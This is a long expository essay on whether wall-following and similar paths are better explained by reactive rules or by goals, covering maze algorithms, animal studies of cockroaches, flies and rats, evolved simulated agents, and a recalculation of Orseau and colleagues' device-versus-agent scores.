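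A square room, five cells by five, has an exit in the middle of the right-hand wall and a free-standing block in the centre. The mover starts just below the block, facing right, so that its left hand is on the block. It takes one step and finds the cell to its left free, so it turns left and steps up beside the block. It does the same at the other three corners, and after eight moves it is back where it started. It will circle the block forever, although the exit is only three cells from it. If it had started with its hand on the outer wall, it would have found the exit but never touched the block.

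No deterministic reactive rule can make the mover stop circling after a number of laps, because its readings are the same on the hundredth lap as on the first. A rule could make it leave the wall the first time it gets one of these readings, but it would then also leave the wall everywhere else that reading occurs, including places where it should keep following it.

### Why the Pledge algorithm counts turns

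The Pledge algorithm solves this problem with a compass and a running count of turns. Yozh's *Maze runner*, a robotics tutorial, describes it as a version of wall-following that can jump between islands of wall. The mover picks a direction, say north, and goes that way until it hits a wall. It then follows the wall with its left hand, adding 1 to the count for each right turn and subtracting 1 for each left turn. It leaves the wall only when the way north is clear and the count is back at 0.

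In the simple case of a free-standing block, the mover meets the block from below, turns right (+1), reaches the corner and turns left (0). It then faces north with a clear path, so it stops following the wall.

In this case a compass would have been enough, because the mover could have let go as soon as it was able to go north. To see what the count is for, put the mover inside a pocket with an opening on its west side:

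```
. . . . . . . . .
. # # # # # # . .
. # . . . . # . .
. . . . . . # . .
. # . . . . # . .
. # # # # # # . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The mover goes north until it hits the top of the pocket. It turns right and follows the wall east, then south, then west along the bottom. In the lower left corner it turns right again and faces north, with the way ahead clear. With only a compass, it would leave the wall here, go straight past the opening, hit the top again and repeat the same ten moves forever. But its count is 4, so it keeps following the wall. At the opening it turns left (3) and goes out. It then follows the outside of the pocket, turning left to go south (2), left to go east along the bottom (1), and left at the lower right corner to go north (0). With the count at 0, it leaves the wall, and nothing blocks its way.

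The mover twice faces north with a free cell ahead and a wall on its left, once inside the pocket and once outside. It has to keep following the wall the first time and leave it the second. If it senses only what is ahead and to its left, the two situations look identical and the compass reading is the same, but the count of turns differs.

A compass gives only the remainder when the turn count is divided by four, since four right turns bring the mover back to the same heading. The extra memory records how many full rotations the mover has made. This number has no upper limit, because a spiral with more windings can take the turn count to 8, 12 or beyond. A mover that can only count up to some fixed number will lose track in a large enough spiral.

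Abelson and diSessa's *Turtle Geometry* (1980) proves that the algorithm works. A full lap round the outside of an obstacle, with the wall on the left, has four more left turns than right turns. The count therefore drops by four on each lap, so it must eventually reach 0 and the mover can't circle forever. On a lap round the inside of a closed room the count rises by four, but such a room has no way out. The full proof also has to rule out endless loops in which the mover keeps leaving walls and meeting them again.

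### Searching every maze

The Pledge algorithm gets the mover to an exit on the outer edge, but Yozh points out that it may miss passages inside the maze and doesn't help find hidden treasure. Searching a whole maze is harder, and mathematicians have studied how much memory it takes by treating the mover as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and reading determine its next move and state. The turn-when-blocked rule needs only four states, one for each direction of the last move.

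Lothar Budach proved in the 1970s that no finite automaton can search every maze. However many states the machine has, some maze contains places it never visits. Part of the difficulty is that the machine eventually repeats itself. In a maze with n cells, a machine with k states has at most n × k combinations of cell and state, and once one recurs, everything after it recurs too. This repetition alone does not prove the theorem, because the repeated path might pass through every cell.

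*Impact of memory size on graph exploration capability* (Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc, 2007) studies networks in which every junction has the same number of passages. It shows that a polynomial increase in the number of states lets an automaton explore networks that it could not explore before.

A finite automaton needs more than its fixed set of states to search every finite maze. Blum and Kozen (1978), in *On the power of the compass*, showed that two pebbles are enough, where a pebble is a marker that the machine can put down, recognise and pick up again. By leaving a pebble on the ground, the machine can tell when it has gone all the way round an obstacle. The distance between two pebbles can also represent a number of any size, which a fixed set of states can't do. The pebbles are an external memory, like the cylinder in the gripper of Nolfi's robot. LaValle notes in the textbook section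 *Algorithms for maze searching* that a robot following Blum and Kozen's strategy is guaranteed to find its target, although it does not have a map at the end.

### What an escape would show

An animal that circles a free-standing block twice and then leaves it for the outer wall can't be following the hand-on-wall rule. It may remember something about its earlier laps, but an animal doesn't need memory if it can see the exit across the room or if its movements involve chance. A mover that picks a free neighbouring cell at random at every step will reach every part of a finite, connected maze with probability 1, though it may take a very long time. The maze results therefore show that memory is needed only if the mover's senses are limited and its rule is deterministic.

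Even when memory is the right explanation, the memory may be very simple. The Pledge algorithm refers to a compass direction, a wall and a number, but not to an exit, so a mover that has left the maze will keep going north until it hits something else. The count lets the mover respond differently to two situations that look the same, but doesn't give it any preference about where it ends up.

The same is true of a richer kind of memory. Nolfi describes a wheeled robot that Gigliotta and Nolfi evolved in 2008 to follow the walls of a small maze and signal whenever it returned to a place where it had once found a black disk. Two internal neurons changed slowly in response to what the robot sensed. As it went round, their activity settled into a repeating cycle, with different values at different places in the maze, so the robot could recognise where it was without storing a map in any ordinary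 sense. This memory meant that the robot was no longer purely reactive. But the two neurons tracked its location, and nothing about them suggests that it wanted to find the disk again. Evidence of such a wish would have to come from something else.

The planning for Blum and Kozen's strategy, like that for Kaelbling's compiled circuits, was finished before the robot started. LaValle calls Blum and Kozen themselves the "planner" because they found a plan that works in every maze.

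## Whether animals follow walls by a simple rule

Biologists can't read an animal's rules directly, so they have to infer them from the paths it takes. Many species, from insects to mammals, keep close to the walls when put in an enclosed space. The usual name for this tendency is *thigmotaxis*, from the Greek word for touch. *Particle-Environment Interactions In Arbitrary Dimensions* (2022) defines the word broadly as movement in response to touch and narrowly as staying near walls. The name can mislead, because an animal may stay near a wall for reasons unrelated to touch.

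### Why an animal might stay near a wall

In *Modeling Drosophila Positional Preferences in Open Field Arenas*, Soibam, Goldfeder and colleagues (2012) review explanations for why fruit flies stay near walls. A fly may find contact with a wall arousing and seek it out. It may avoid the open middle of the floor, where it has no cover from predators. It may be exploring the boundary, perhaps to find a way out. Or it may have no interest in walls and just tend to keep going in the same direction. An animal that does this will soon reach the edge of any closed room, and it will stay there if it turns no more than it has to. Such persistence is common in animals. Long-legged ants, for example, hold their direction for about a second at a time, according to *Stochastic modeling of long-legged ant A. gracilipes locomotion in laboratory experiments* (2026).

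Some of these explanations fit flies badly. Blind flies also follow walls, so the sight of open space is probably not the main reason. Flies prefer the outer wall of an arena to walls inside it, although both offer the same contact.

*Capturing continuous, long timescale behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster postural data* suggests that flies follow walls because they are exploring the boundary, possibly to escape. The flies spent less time near the edge after the third day, as expected if the arena had become familiar. But they were living on incomplete food, became less active from the fourth day and all died within eight days, so they may have spent less time there because they were growing weak.

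An animal that follows a boundary can also reach an exit without looking for it. *Escape dynamics of confined undulating worms* (2023) tracked aquatic worms in flat, transparent chambers, where they moved along the edge until they reached an exit passage. A one-dimensional random walk reproduces how long this takes. The model worm moves along the wall, tends to keep its direction and sometimes reverses. Nothing in the model represents the exit, but the model also doesn't reproduce the detailed movements of the worm's body.

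### Curved walls

In a round or rectangular arena, all of these explanations predict much the same path. The wall is concave, so it keeps curving or bending into the path of an animal moving along it. The animal can go straight until the wall blocks it, turn just enough to continue, and repeat this all the way round.

*Interpreting animal wall-following behavior* (Creed and Miller, 1990) distinguishes passive, or barrier-directed, wall-following from active wall-following. A passive wall-follower stays beside the wall only because the wall blocks its path, while an active one steers to stay beside the wall even when its path is no longer blocked. Creed and Miller used computer simulations and experiments with American cockroaches to show that adding convex curves to an arena makes it easy to tell the two apart. A convex wall, like the outside of a round pillar, curves away from an animal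 running along it, so a passive wall-follower continues straight ahead and leaves the wall.

Some geometry shows how much steering a curve demands. If an animal leaves a curve of radius R in a straight line and runs a distance s, its distance from the wall is

√(R² + s²) − R, or roughly s²/2R when s is small.

An animal that walks straight for 10 cm as the wall curves away from it ends up about 1 cm from the wall if the curve is one metre in diameter. To stay beside the wall, it would have to turn about 11 degrees over that distance. On a curve 20 cm in diameter, the gap is about 4 cm and the necessary turn is 57 degrees. Testing an animal on a range of curves therefore shows whether it steers and how well.

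Biologists had considered the American cockroach strongly thigmotactic, meaning that it tends to stay in contact with surfaces. Creed and Miller found that more than half of running cockroaches left convex curves less than 1 m in diameter. Much of their apparent attachment to walls may therefore have come from the shape of the experimental arenas.

The turn-when-blocked rule is a passive wall-follower and would fail this test. The way ahead is free at the start of a convex curve, so the triangle would go straight on, as it did at the end of the jutting block. The hand-on-wall rule would pass, but it is also reactive and nearly as short. Passing the test therefore does not show that an animal wants to be near the wall.

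In a large goggle-shaped tank, blind Mexican cavefish followed a convex wall more often than chance would predict, although they did so less as the curve became tighter. When experimenters disabled the lateral line, the organ that detects water movements, the fish became worse at following convex walls but not concave or straight ones. This would be expected if fish need little sensing to follow a concave wall, because the wall blocks their path and largely forces them to turn along it.

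### Steering with an antenna

The cockroach also steers actively as it follows a wall, however. Camhi and Johnson (1999), in *High-frequency steering maneuvers mediated by tactile cues*, studied the same species and found that it uses its antennae to keep a constant distance from a wall. The faster it runs, the closer it stays. When the wall had accordion-like folds, the cockroaches followed them with up to 25 body turns per second for short periods, staying close to the wall without hitting the parts that stuck out.

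These results are compatible with Creed and Miller's. More than half of the cockroaches left the curve, but many others may have stayed on it, and an animal that can steer along a wall may not always do so.

The animal appears to get the information for its turns from the flagellum, the long flexible part of the antenna. The point where the flagellum touches the wall, or the resulting bend, indicates how far away the wall is. Camhi and Johnson describe this as a one-dimensional sensory map. The word "map" may be confusing, because the antenna doesn't store a layout of the room. It only gives the current distance to the wall, which a reactive policy can use.

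Cockroaches need some control of this kind because the mechanics of running do not keep them on course. *Task level control of rapid wall following* uses a mechanical model of running in which the body recovers by itself from most disturbances, but not from changes in speed or direction. An animal knocked off its heading will therefore stay off it unless it steers back.

Cowan, Lee and Full, in *Dynamical control of antennal wall following in the American cockroach*, worked out a control model from recordings of cockroaches that ran along angled walls. In their model the antenna measures both the distance to the wall and how fast the animal is approaching it. Engineers call this proportional-derivative control. A simplified version is:

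rate of turning towards the wall = K₁(d − d₀) + K₂d′

Here d is the distance to the wall, d₀ is the distance the animal keeps, and d′ is the rate at which d grows. K₁ and K₂ are positive numbers that set how strongly the animal responds.

To see why the second term is necessary, suppose that a cockroach is too far from the wall and responds only to distance. It turns towards the wall and keeps turning until it reaches the right distance, but by then it is heading straight for the wall at an angle. It overshoots, turns away, and overshoots again on the other side. For a cockroach running at speed v at a small angle to the wall, the rule gives

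d″ = −vK₁(d − d₀) − vK₂d′,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Without the last term there is no friction, and the cockroach would swing back and forth forever. With it, the swings die away.

Recordings from the antenna suggest that the cockroach has the information it needs. According to Georgia Tech's *How antennae encode mechanical stimuli for tactile navigation* (2015), the antennal neurons together carry both the distance and the rate of approach. They also remain active for about 300 milliseconds after the antenna has moved against a wall for only 40 milliseconds. This activity is a very brief memory, so a cockroach that uses it is not strictly reactive.

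A cockroach's turns therefore do roughly follow a fixed rule linking antenna to legs, at least when it runs fast along a wall. But unlike the turn-when-blocked rule, this one has a target, the distance d₀. In perceptual control theory, this target counts as a goal, as a thermostat's does. The goal is very limited, since it concerns only the next few millimetres and gives no reason for staying beside the wall.

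### Two rules for a fly

Soibam and colleagues tested whether local rules can also explain where an animal spends its time in a whole arena. They filmed fruit flies in arenas 7 mm high. In a circular arena with a radius of 4.2 cm, the flies spent over 90% of their time within 6 mm of the edge, a strip that makes up only about 27% of the floor.

The first of their model's two components is directional persistence. At each time step, the model fly moves a random distance r and turns by a random angle φ from its previous direction. Soibam and colleagues measured the probabilities P(r, φ) from 272 paths through the middle of the circular arena, where they assumed the walls had no effect. Real flies mostly continued roughly straight ahead and took shorter steps when they turned sharply.

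The second component is wall attraction. Each point of wall in front of the model fly and less than R = 6 mm away pulls on it with a force that decreases steadily with distance d:

f(d) = k(R − d) for d < R, and 0 otherwise.

At each step, the model adds the effect of all these pulls to the random movement. Soibam and colleagues chose the strength k that best reproduced how much time real flies spent at each distance from the edge of the circular arena. They then used the same k in arenas of other shapes. The model includes no fear of the centre, search for an exit, preference for corners or distinction between outer and inner walls.

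The model did well in four of these arenas:

- In a square arena, flies spent more time in the corners than along the walls, and so did the model fly. A corner has more points of wall within reach, so it pulls harder, and a fly that tends to go straight takes longer to turn round and leave.
- In a circular arena with a cross of walls in the middle, both the flies and the model fly preferred the outer wall to the cross.
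- In an arena with several circular walls inside one another, both preferred the outermost ring. Persistence carries the model fly outwards through the gaps in the walls, and few of its paths lead back in.
- An hourglass-shaped arena tested for active wall-following. A fly that reached the narrow channel between the two chambers could follow the wall round the bend into the next chamber or carry straight on across the gap. An index of these choices is positive if straight crossings are more common and negative if wall-following is. It was −0.19 for the flies and −0.24 for the model.

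The hourglass result is the most informative on whether wall-following is passive. An earlier model with directional persistence alone couldn't account for flies that followed the convex part of the wall in this arena, so flies are active wall-followers to some extent.

The model reproduces the flies' preference for outer walls with a force that treats every wall alike, so the preference need not mean that flies recognise the limits of their territory. But Soibam and colleagues compared only the share of time spent in each zone or the number of crossings, and the model and the flies could match on these totals while taking quite different paths. Finding no significant difference between them also doesn't prove that they were the same.

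### Where the two rules fall short

The model had more trouble with complicated shapes. In a spiral arena with a continuous wall, moving straight ahead tends to lead a fly towards the centre rather than the outer edge. A fly that knew the location of the arena's outer edge could still prefer it. Soibam and colleagues built two double spirals to test this, with mixed results. In one, real flies spent more time in the outer zone than the model predicted and less in part of the centre. In the other, they used the centre and the outer spiral equally, as the model predicted, but spent more time in the inner spiral than predicted.

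They also tried an arena shaped like Texas, which has several sharp corners. The model reproduced the general pattern but predicted too little time in the sharp corners and too much in the interior. Changing the formula for the attraction so that it reached further or faded differently did not solve the problem.

Soibam and colleagues also tested the model on four mutant strains of flies, three of them with visual defects. They estimated new values for both components from each strain's behaviour in the circular arena. The model then predicted the mutants' behaviour around the internal cross fairly well, but it often failed in the square arena, mostly because it misjudged the time they spent in the corners. Completely blind flies spent the least time there, which suggests that sight helps to make corners attractive, an effect the model leaves out.

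Soibam and colleagues propose that a sharp corner may be a "safe haven", or potential shelter, for a fly. They also suggest that flies may form some overall representation of the arena. Either would make it more natural to attribute a goal to the fly. But they also suggest that flies may respond to wall ends and irregular walls by a local rule more complicated than the one in the model. Neither the failure of two rules nor Morgan's canon settles whether a third rule would work. An experiment that gave flies equally sharp corners with more or less cover would be better evidence.

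In the model, "wall attraction" is a rule, though the name sounds like a wish to be near walls. The rule takes the positions of nearby points of wall as input and shifts the fly's next step, much as gravity changes the path of a stone. Soibam and colleagues state that this does not settle why flies approach walls. The same force could arise because walking on walls is safer, because flies meet more food odours there, or because a wall is a good place to take off from.

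### Walls that push

A mover can stay near walls without being attracted to them. *RatInABox, a toolkit for modelling locomotion and neuronal activity in continuous environments* (George, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) presents software that generates rat-like movement for research on the brain. The simulated rat's speed and turning vary smoothly at random, with settings taken from recordings of real rats. The walls repel it slightly, but it still spends more time near walls and corners than in the open, and the time it spends at different distances from the wall closely matches data from real rats.

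George and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive and attribute it to the repulsion combined with the simulated rat's limited turning speed. Their equations show that the kind of repulsion also matters. Two effects operate within 10 cm of a wall. One acts like a spring, changing the rat's velocity and so turning it back towards the middle. The other moves the rat back slightly at each step without changing its velocity, so the rat keeps heading for the wall without getting much closer. It stays there until its random turning takes it elsewhere.

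A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the strength of the two effects:

spring: 3(1 − λ)²  
conveyor belt: 6λ²

At λ = 0, only the spring operates and there is no wall-hugging effect. At λ = 1, only the conveyor belt operates and the effect is strong. The default of 0.5 gives the spring a strength of 0.75 and the conveyor belt 1.5. Anyone watching the simulated rat would probably say it likes being near walls, although the walls only push it away.

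George and colleagues included λ so that users could adjust the amount of wall-hugging. They do not claim that real rats work this way. Their model shows the weaker but still useful point that this pattern doesn't require a preference for walls.

An even simpler rule appears in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), which also simulates animal paths for research on the brain. Let **d** be the direction in which the simulated animal is moving and **n** the direction that points straight away from the nearest wall. When the animal is close to a wall and moving towards it, the program removes the part of **d** that points into the wall:

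**d**∥ = **d** − (**d** · **n**)**n**

It then blends **d** with **d**∥, giving **d**∥ more weight when the animal is closer to the wall or moving faster. An animal that approaches at an angle turns smoothly until it is running alongside the wall. The rule only prevents a collision, even though the resulting path looks like deliberate wall-following.

Neither program steers the mover back to a wall that curves away, so both should fail Creed and Miller's test. They can explain why rodents spend so much time at the edge of an ordinary box, but not active wall-following.

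Physical robots have shown the same thing. UC Davis' *Robots That Act Like Rats* describes foot-long robots that Sanjay Joshi and Jeffrey Schank built with roughly the shape and senses of a rat pup. Pups seven to ten days old are blind and deaf. In a rectangular arena, they move until they hit a wall, feel their way along it to a corner and mostly stay there. The robots were programmed to stay in contact with objects they touched, but not to follow walls or stick in corners. They did both, although they kept circling the arena instead of settling in a corner as the pups did.

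The robots also favoured one wall over the others, and when the researchers re-analysed their recordings of the pups, they found that the pups did too. This is better evidence for a simple rule than a match with behaviour the researchers already knew about. However, a rule to stay in contact with whatever the robot touches is almost a rule to follow walls, so the robots are a less striking example than a rat that is repelled by walls.

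### Wall-following that evolved in a simulation

A programmer chose the rules in all these models. Lecheval and Mann (2023), in *Smart self-propelled particles*, instead let rules evolve to see which would do best at a given task. Each simulated animal moved at constant speed in a square arena and sensed only its distance and angle to the nearest point of wall. A reactive, deterministic neural network with 13 adjustable numbers turned these two readings into a change of direction.

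As in Nolfi's experiments, the networks evolved through random changes and selection, here with 20,000 animals in each of 150 generations. An animal "died" if it crossed the edge of the arena. Lecheval and Mann repeated the process with two different ways of scoring:

- When the score was the length of time an animal survived, the best animals moved back and forth along a short line. They couldn't stop moving, so this was the nearest they could get to standing still.
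- When the score was the number of different squares an animal visited, out of 400, the best animals spent most of their time following the edge, with occasional trips into the middle.

On average, the explorers turned away from a wall when close to it, left if the wall was on the right and right if it was on the left. Somewhat farther away, they were also weakly attracted to it. An observer would therefore see an animal that follows walls, even though its rule at close range is to avoid them. "It wants to avoid walls" seemed a poor description of the triangle's path. It would fairly describe how these animals respond to a wall, but it wouldn't predict that they spend their time near one.

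On average, the avoidance rule resembles one that researchers had earlier measured in a small fish, the rummy-nose tetra. But individual animals with equally good scores had different rules far from the wall and were alike mainly close to it, where a mistake was fatal. Their turns in the middle of the arena looked random when Lecheval and Mann pooled them, although each animal followed a deterministic rule. A researcher who pools data from many real animals could likewise arrive at a rule that none of them follows.

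In this simulation, exploration explains why the rule exists. An evolved animal has no record of the squares it has visited and can't tell whether the next one is new. It follows walls because its ancestors scored well by doing so. Exploration is therefore part of what Dretske calls the structuring cause of the behavior, but the animal doesn't represent exploration. The same could be true of real animals that follow walls when they explore.

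Some animals may still follow walls for safety. The walls were the only danger in this arena, but a mouse in a field is at risk from owls and may be safest beside a wall.

### Stress, drugs and anxiety

Researchers who work with rodents usually assume that staying near walls reflects anxiety. In the *open field test*, which dates from 1934, they put an animal in an unfamiliar, walled arena and record where it goes. They assume that its drive to explore conflicts with its drive to avoid predators. *Approach–Avoidance Conflict Paradigms in Animal and Human Studies of Anxiety* describes staying near the walls as a core indicator of anxiety. The main evidence is that benzodiazepines, which reduce anxiety in people, make rodents spend more time in the centre.

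A comparison of mice with artificial agents seems to support a role for danger in wall-following. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) gave mice and reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn from reward) the task of crossing a hexagonal arena to a goal without being caught. About 70% of the mice's paths stayed mostly within a tenth of the arena's diameter of a wall. None of the agents' paths did, because they took direct routes. The paper links the difference to the mice's avoidance of risk.

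That may be right, but the comparison doesn't test it. The agents had learned only this task, whereas the mice already had habits from evolution and experience. A mouse with a built-in rule for steering along walls would differ from the agents in the same way, whether or not it was anxious.

Some experimenters are cautious for a similar reason. *Neurobehavioral Consequences of the 5′-AMP-Induced Torpor-like Hypothermic State* reports that mice entered the centre less often after a chemical put them into a state like hibernation, but kept moving along the walls. It favours anxiety as the explanation, partly because mice that were only saving energy should have moved less everywhere. But it acknowledges that saving energy could also fit the data and that the open field test can't establish anxiety by itself. *Cognitive flexibility deficits differ between the sexes* also notes that the link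 between wall-hugging and anxiety may be limited or insufficiently validated.

The most extensive recent evidence comes from flies. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) tested whether wall-following reflects how good or bad a fly's condition is. They claim only that flies may share some of the basic bodily and neural states behind human emotions, not that flies have feelings. Most of their experiments tracked single male flies for ten minutes in round arenas 1 cm across.

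Flies generally stayed closer to the wall after isolation, starvation, lack of sleep, tapping, heat or electric shocks. When they had food, company or rest again, their behaviour usually moved back towards normal. Diazepam, a benzodiazepine, reduced wall-following without changing how much the flies walked, so sluggishness doesn't explain the effect. Drinking 10% ethanol didn't reduce wall-following and, if anything, slightly increased it. Silencing a group of neurons that signal reward made flies follow the wall more, while activating them made flies follow it less.

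An earlier study had found that raising and lowering the level of a protein that transports serotonin had opposite effects on wall-following. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues confirmed that raising the level reduced wall-following, but in their experiment lowering the level also reduced it.

The size of the arena also complicates the comparison with Soibam and colleagues' model. No point in a 1 cm arena is more than 5 mm from the wall, so the entire floor lies within the 6 mm strip that they treated as the edge. The experiments with stress and drugs therefore mostly measured shifts of a few millimetres inside that strip. However, Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues found that tapping also increased wall-following in arenas of 2.2 and 5.8 cm, so the effect is less likely to depend on the tiny arena.

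Soibam and colleagues' mutants suggest that straighter walking is not the whole explanation for how long flies spend at the edge. Three of the four strains walked straighter than ordinary flies, yet all four spent less time at the edge, between 72% and 79% compared with 88%. Stress could still keep a passive wall-follower closer to the edge by making it walk straighter. Total walking activity doesn't rule this out, because a fly can walk the same distance with more or fewer turns.

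A simple rule and an anxiety-like state are compatible explanations. *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators* suggests that directional persistence can produce wall-following and that an anxiety-like state probably modifies it. In the two-rule model, diazepam might reduce the strength of attraction, k, and starvation might increase it. The fly would still be following a rule, but the rule's parameters would depend on the fly's condition.

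A fly's wall-following varies with hunger, isolation and lack of sleep. A starved fly and a fed fly can therefore respond differently to the same wall, which counts against the idea that flies follow walls by a purely reactive rule. By Barandiaran and colleagues' standard, this variation also gives wall-following a better claim than a fixed local reflex to be something the whole animal does, and so strengthens the case for the turns being the fly's own.

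## Whether the rule predicts the path better than a goal does

Researchers who modelled flies, rats and cockroaches compared rules with the animals' behaviour but seldom with goals, so a goal might have fitted the behaviour better even where a rule fitted well. Orseau and colleagues provide the common scale needed to compare rules with goals. Each description must assign a probability to every move the triangle might make next, and the better description is the one that assigned higher probabilities to the moves the triangle then made.

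### Scoring a path

Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* when they describe it by a mapping from inputs to outputs (a rule), and an *agent* when they describe it by the function it optimises (a goal).

An observer doesn't know in advance which table of responses the triangle might follow, or which balloon it might be after. The comparison is therefore between two *mixtures*, one of response tables and one of goals. Each mixture is a weighted average of the predictions of many candidates, and candidates that predict badly lose weight as the path goes on.

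The device mixture covers the 24 contexts of the triangle's table, each a combination of its last move and the kind of cell ahead. Within each context, every way of dividing the probability among the four moves starts out equally likely. Averaging over all of these comes down to counting. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made a certain move on k of those occasions, the predicted probability of that move next time is

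(k + 1) / (n + 4).

The first prediction in any context is 1/4, which is a pure guess. If the triangle then makes the same move every time, the next predictions are 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. Multiplying n of these fractions together gives

6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

Nobody supplies the turn-when-blocked rule to the mixture, which has to learn the rule from the path, one entry at a time.

The agent mixture has four candidates, which are the goals of reaching the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. For each goal, the program works out beforehand which moves are best from every cell. The agent need not be perfect. It makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the mixture averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. For a path of T moves, of which T⁺ were best moves, the probability is the product of three things:

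- 1/m for each best move, where m is the number of equally good moves available at that point
- 1/(4 − m) for each of the other moves
- 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)), where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves out of T

If every move was a best move, C(T, T⁺) is 1 and the last factor is 1/(T + 1). This factor is less than 1 because the agent's reliability was not known in advance. The four goals have equal weight.

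Bayes' rule then combines the two sides. Before the triangle moves, the observer gives devices and agents a probability of 1/2 each. If the device mixture gave the whole path a probability of M_d and the agent mixture gave it M_g, then

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Since M_d and M_g are usually tiny, Orseau and colleagues report their negative natural logarithms, in units called *nats*. Lower scores are better. A perfect prediction scores 0, and assigning equal probability to four possible moves adds ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per move. With equal priors, a lead of d nats means odds of e^d to 1, so 3 nats is about 20 to 1 and 7 nats is about 1,100 to 1.

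### The triangle's scores

The last column below is the difference between the two published scores.

| Path | Device | Agent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 6.85 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 11.49 |
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 19.47 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, 25.46 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 2.47 |

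The method can detect a goal even when the triangle pursues it inefficiently. The triangle took 66 moves to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the method still clearly favoured the agent description. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the wasted moves.

The published figures for wall-following are inconsistent. Below the two scores, Orseau and colleagues print the negative logarithm of the final probability that the triangle is an agent. With equal priors and such a large lead, this should equal the difference between the scores, 25.46, but their table has 17.24. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which. This doesn't change the verdict, because even a lead of 17.24 nats would mean odds of about 30 million to one in favour of the device.

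The figures for circling contain a smaller error, where the printed value is 19.40 but the difference is 19.47. If the triangle circled the same four cells for its 25 moves, the device formula gives 18.08 instead of 18.01, which would make all three numbers agree.

The random path is the easiest to check because Orseau and colleagues list how often the triangle made each move in each context. Putting those counts into the device formula gives exactly 141.64. The counts also show how short observations can mislead. The triangle came up against a wall four times after moving up, and it went right all four times. Someone who saw only those moves would have seen perfect wall-following, although the triangle was moving at random.

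The device mixture ends with a probability of 0.92 for this random path, but that isn't evidence that the triangle was following a rule. Guessing at every step would have scored 138.63 over 100 moves, which is better than either mixture. The method assumes that every path comes from either a device or an agent, so the two probabilities must add up to 1 even when neither mixture predicts the path better than guessing.

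For circling, guessing would have scored 34.66 over 25 moves on the same benchmark, and the agent mixture did worse, at 37.48. The device description beat the agent mixture by a huge margin, but the mixture was a very weak comparison.

### The goals that were left out

The main objection to the wall-following result is that the goals compared with the rule were just as poorly chosen. The list included only balloons as goals, so "it wants to avoid walls" was never tested. The scores show that the triangle wasn't heading efficiently for a balloon, but nobody watching it would have suggested that it was.

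Another experiment by Orseau and colleagues shows how much the list of goals can matter. The triangle set off towards one balloon, then changed course and went to another. With only fixed goals on the list, the device description scored 64.49 nats and the agent description 92.14, where lower is better. They then allowed the agent to change its goal along the way, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. The agent description's score fell to 30.30, more than 34 nats better than the device description's. Orseau and colleagues took the idea from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), which found in an experiment with people that observers allow for such changes of goal.

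The path and the device mixture were the same both times. With the original set of goals, the device led by 27.66 nats, more than its lead for wall-following, but a slightly richer set of goals overturned that lead. A large lead over the listed goals is therefore weak evidence about goals not on the list.

Only the demonstration has this limit. In the method's general version, a goal can depend on everything the system has sensed and done, so an observer can enter "avoid walls" as a goal once they define it exactly.

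### Two laps of an empty room

The following figures are not from Orseau and colleagues. They are a new calculation that applies the published formulas to goals about walls.

The triangle is in an empty room seven cells by seven, so a lap round the edge takes 24 moves. It starts in the bottom left corner, facing the left wall, and follows the turn-when-blocked rule. It moves up first and goes round clockwise.

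On each side of the room, the triangle turns once with a wall ahead and then goes straight on five times with a free cell ahead. One lap therefore takes it through four wall contexts once each and four free-cell contexts five times each. By the counting formula, each wall context contributes a probability of 1/4 and each free-cell context contributes 1/56. The device mixture scores

4 ln 4 + 4 ln 56 = 21.65.

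After two laps, the triangle has been in these contexts twice and ten times. The probabilities are 1/10 and 1/286, and the score is

4 ln 10 + 4 ln 286 = 31.83.

On the most modest reading of "avoid walls", the triangle wants *never to bump* into a wall, and any move to a free cell is as good as any other. There are two such moves in a corner and three everywhere else along the edge. All of the triangle's moves qualify, so the only other cost is the logarithm of T + 1. The score after one lap is

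4 ln 2 + 20 ln 3 + ln 25 = 27.96,

and after two laps it is 8 ln 2 + 40 ln 3 + ln 49 = 53.38.

Perhaps the triangle wants to *keep moving beside the wall*. From any cell on the edge, exactly two moves do this, one in each direction. The scores are

24 ln 2 + ln 25 = 19.85 and 48 ln 2 + ln 49 = 37.16.

Finally, the triangle's goal might be to *go round clockwise*. Only one move is then best at each step, so the only remaining penalty is for not knowing how reliable the triangle is. The scores are ln 25 = 3.22 and ln 49 = 3.89.

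| Description | One lap | Two laps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, learned from the path | 21.65 | 31.83 |
| Never bump | 27.96 | 53.38 |
| Keep moving beside the wall | 19.85 | 37.16 |
| Go round clockwise | 3.22 | 3.89 |
| Guessing | 33.27 | 66.54 |

The three goal scores don't yet include a penalty for choosing each goal over others, which matters a lot for the third.

If "avoid walls" is read more literally, as the goal of reaching the middle of the floor, it predicts the triangle's path even worse. On each side, the triangle's first three moves bring it closer to the middle cell and the next three take it further away. The score is 36.29 after one lap and 71.51 after two, which is worse than an observer would do by guessing.

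The goal "never bump" predicts the path better than guessing but worse than the rule on both laps. Adding it to Orseau and colleagues' list would not have made the agent description the better predictor in this room. "Keep moving beside the wall" predicts the first lap better than the rule does. An observer who began with equal confidence in this goal and in the device mixture would give the goal a probability of about 86% after 24 moves. The rule catches up about a quarter of the way through the second lap, and by the end of that lap the goal's probability is below 1%.

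Yet the triangle did nothing in the second lap that conflicts with wanting to stay beside the wall. The goal predicts the path less well because it never narrows the next move to fewer than two options, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to its loss at every step. The device mixture's predictions are equally poor at first but improve with repetition. By the tenth time the triangle is in the same context, a correct prediction adds only 0.26 nats. A goal that permits many paths will always end up predicting worse than the mixture if the triangle keeps taking the same path.

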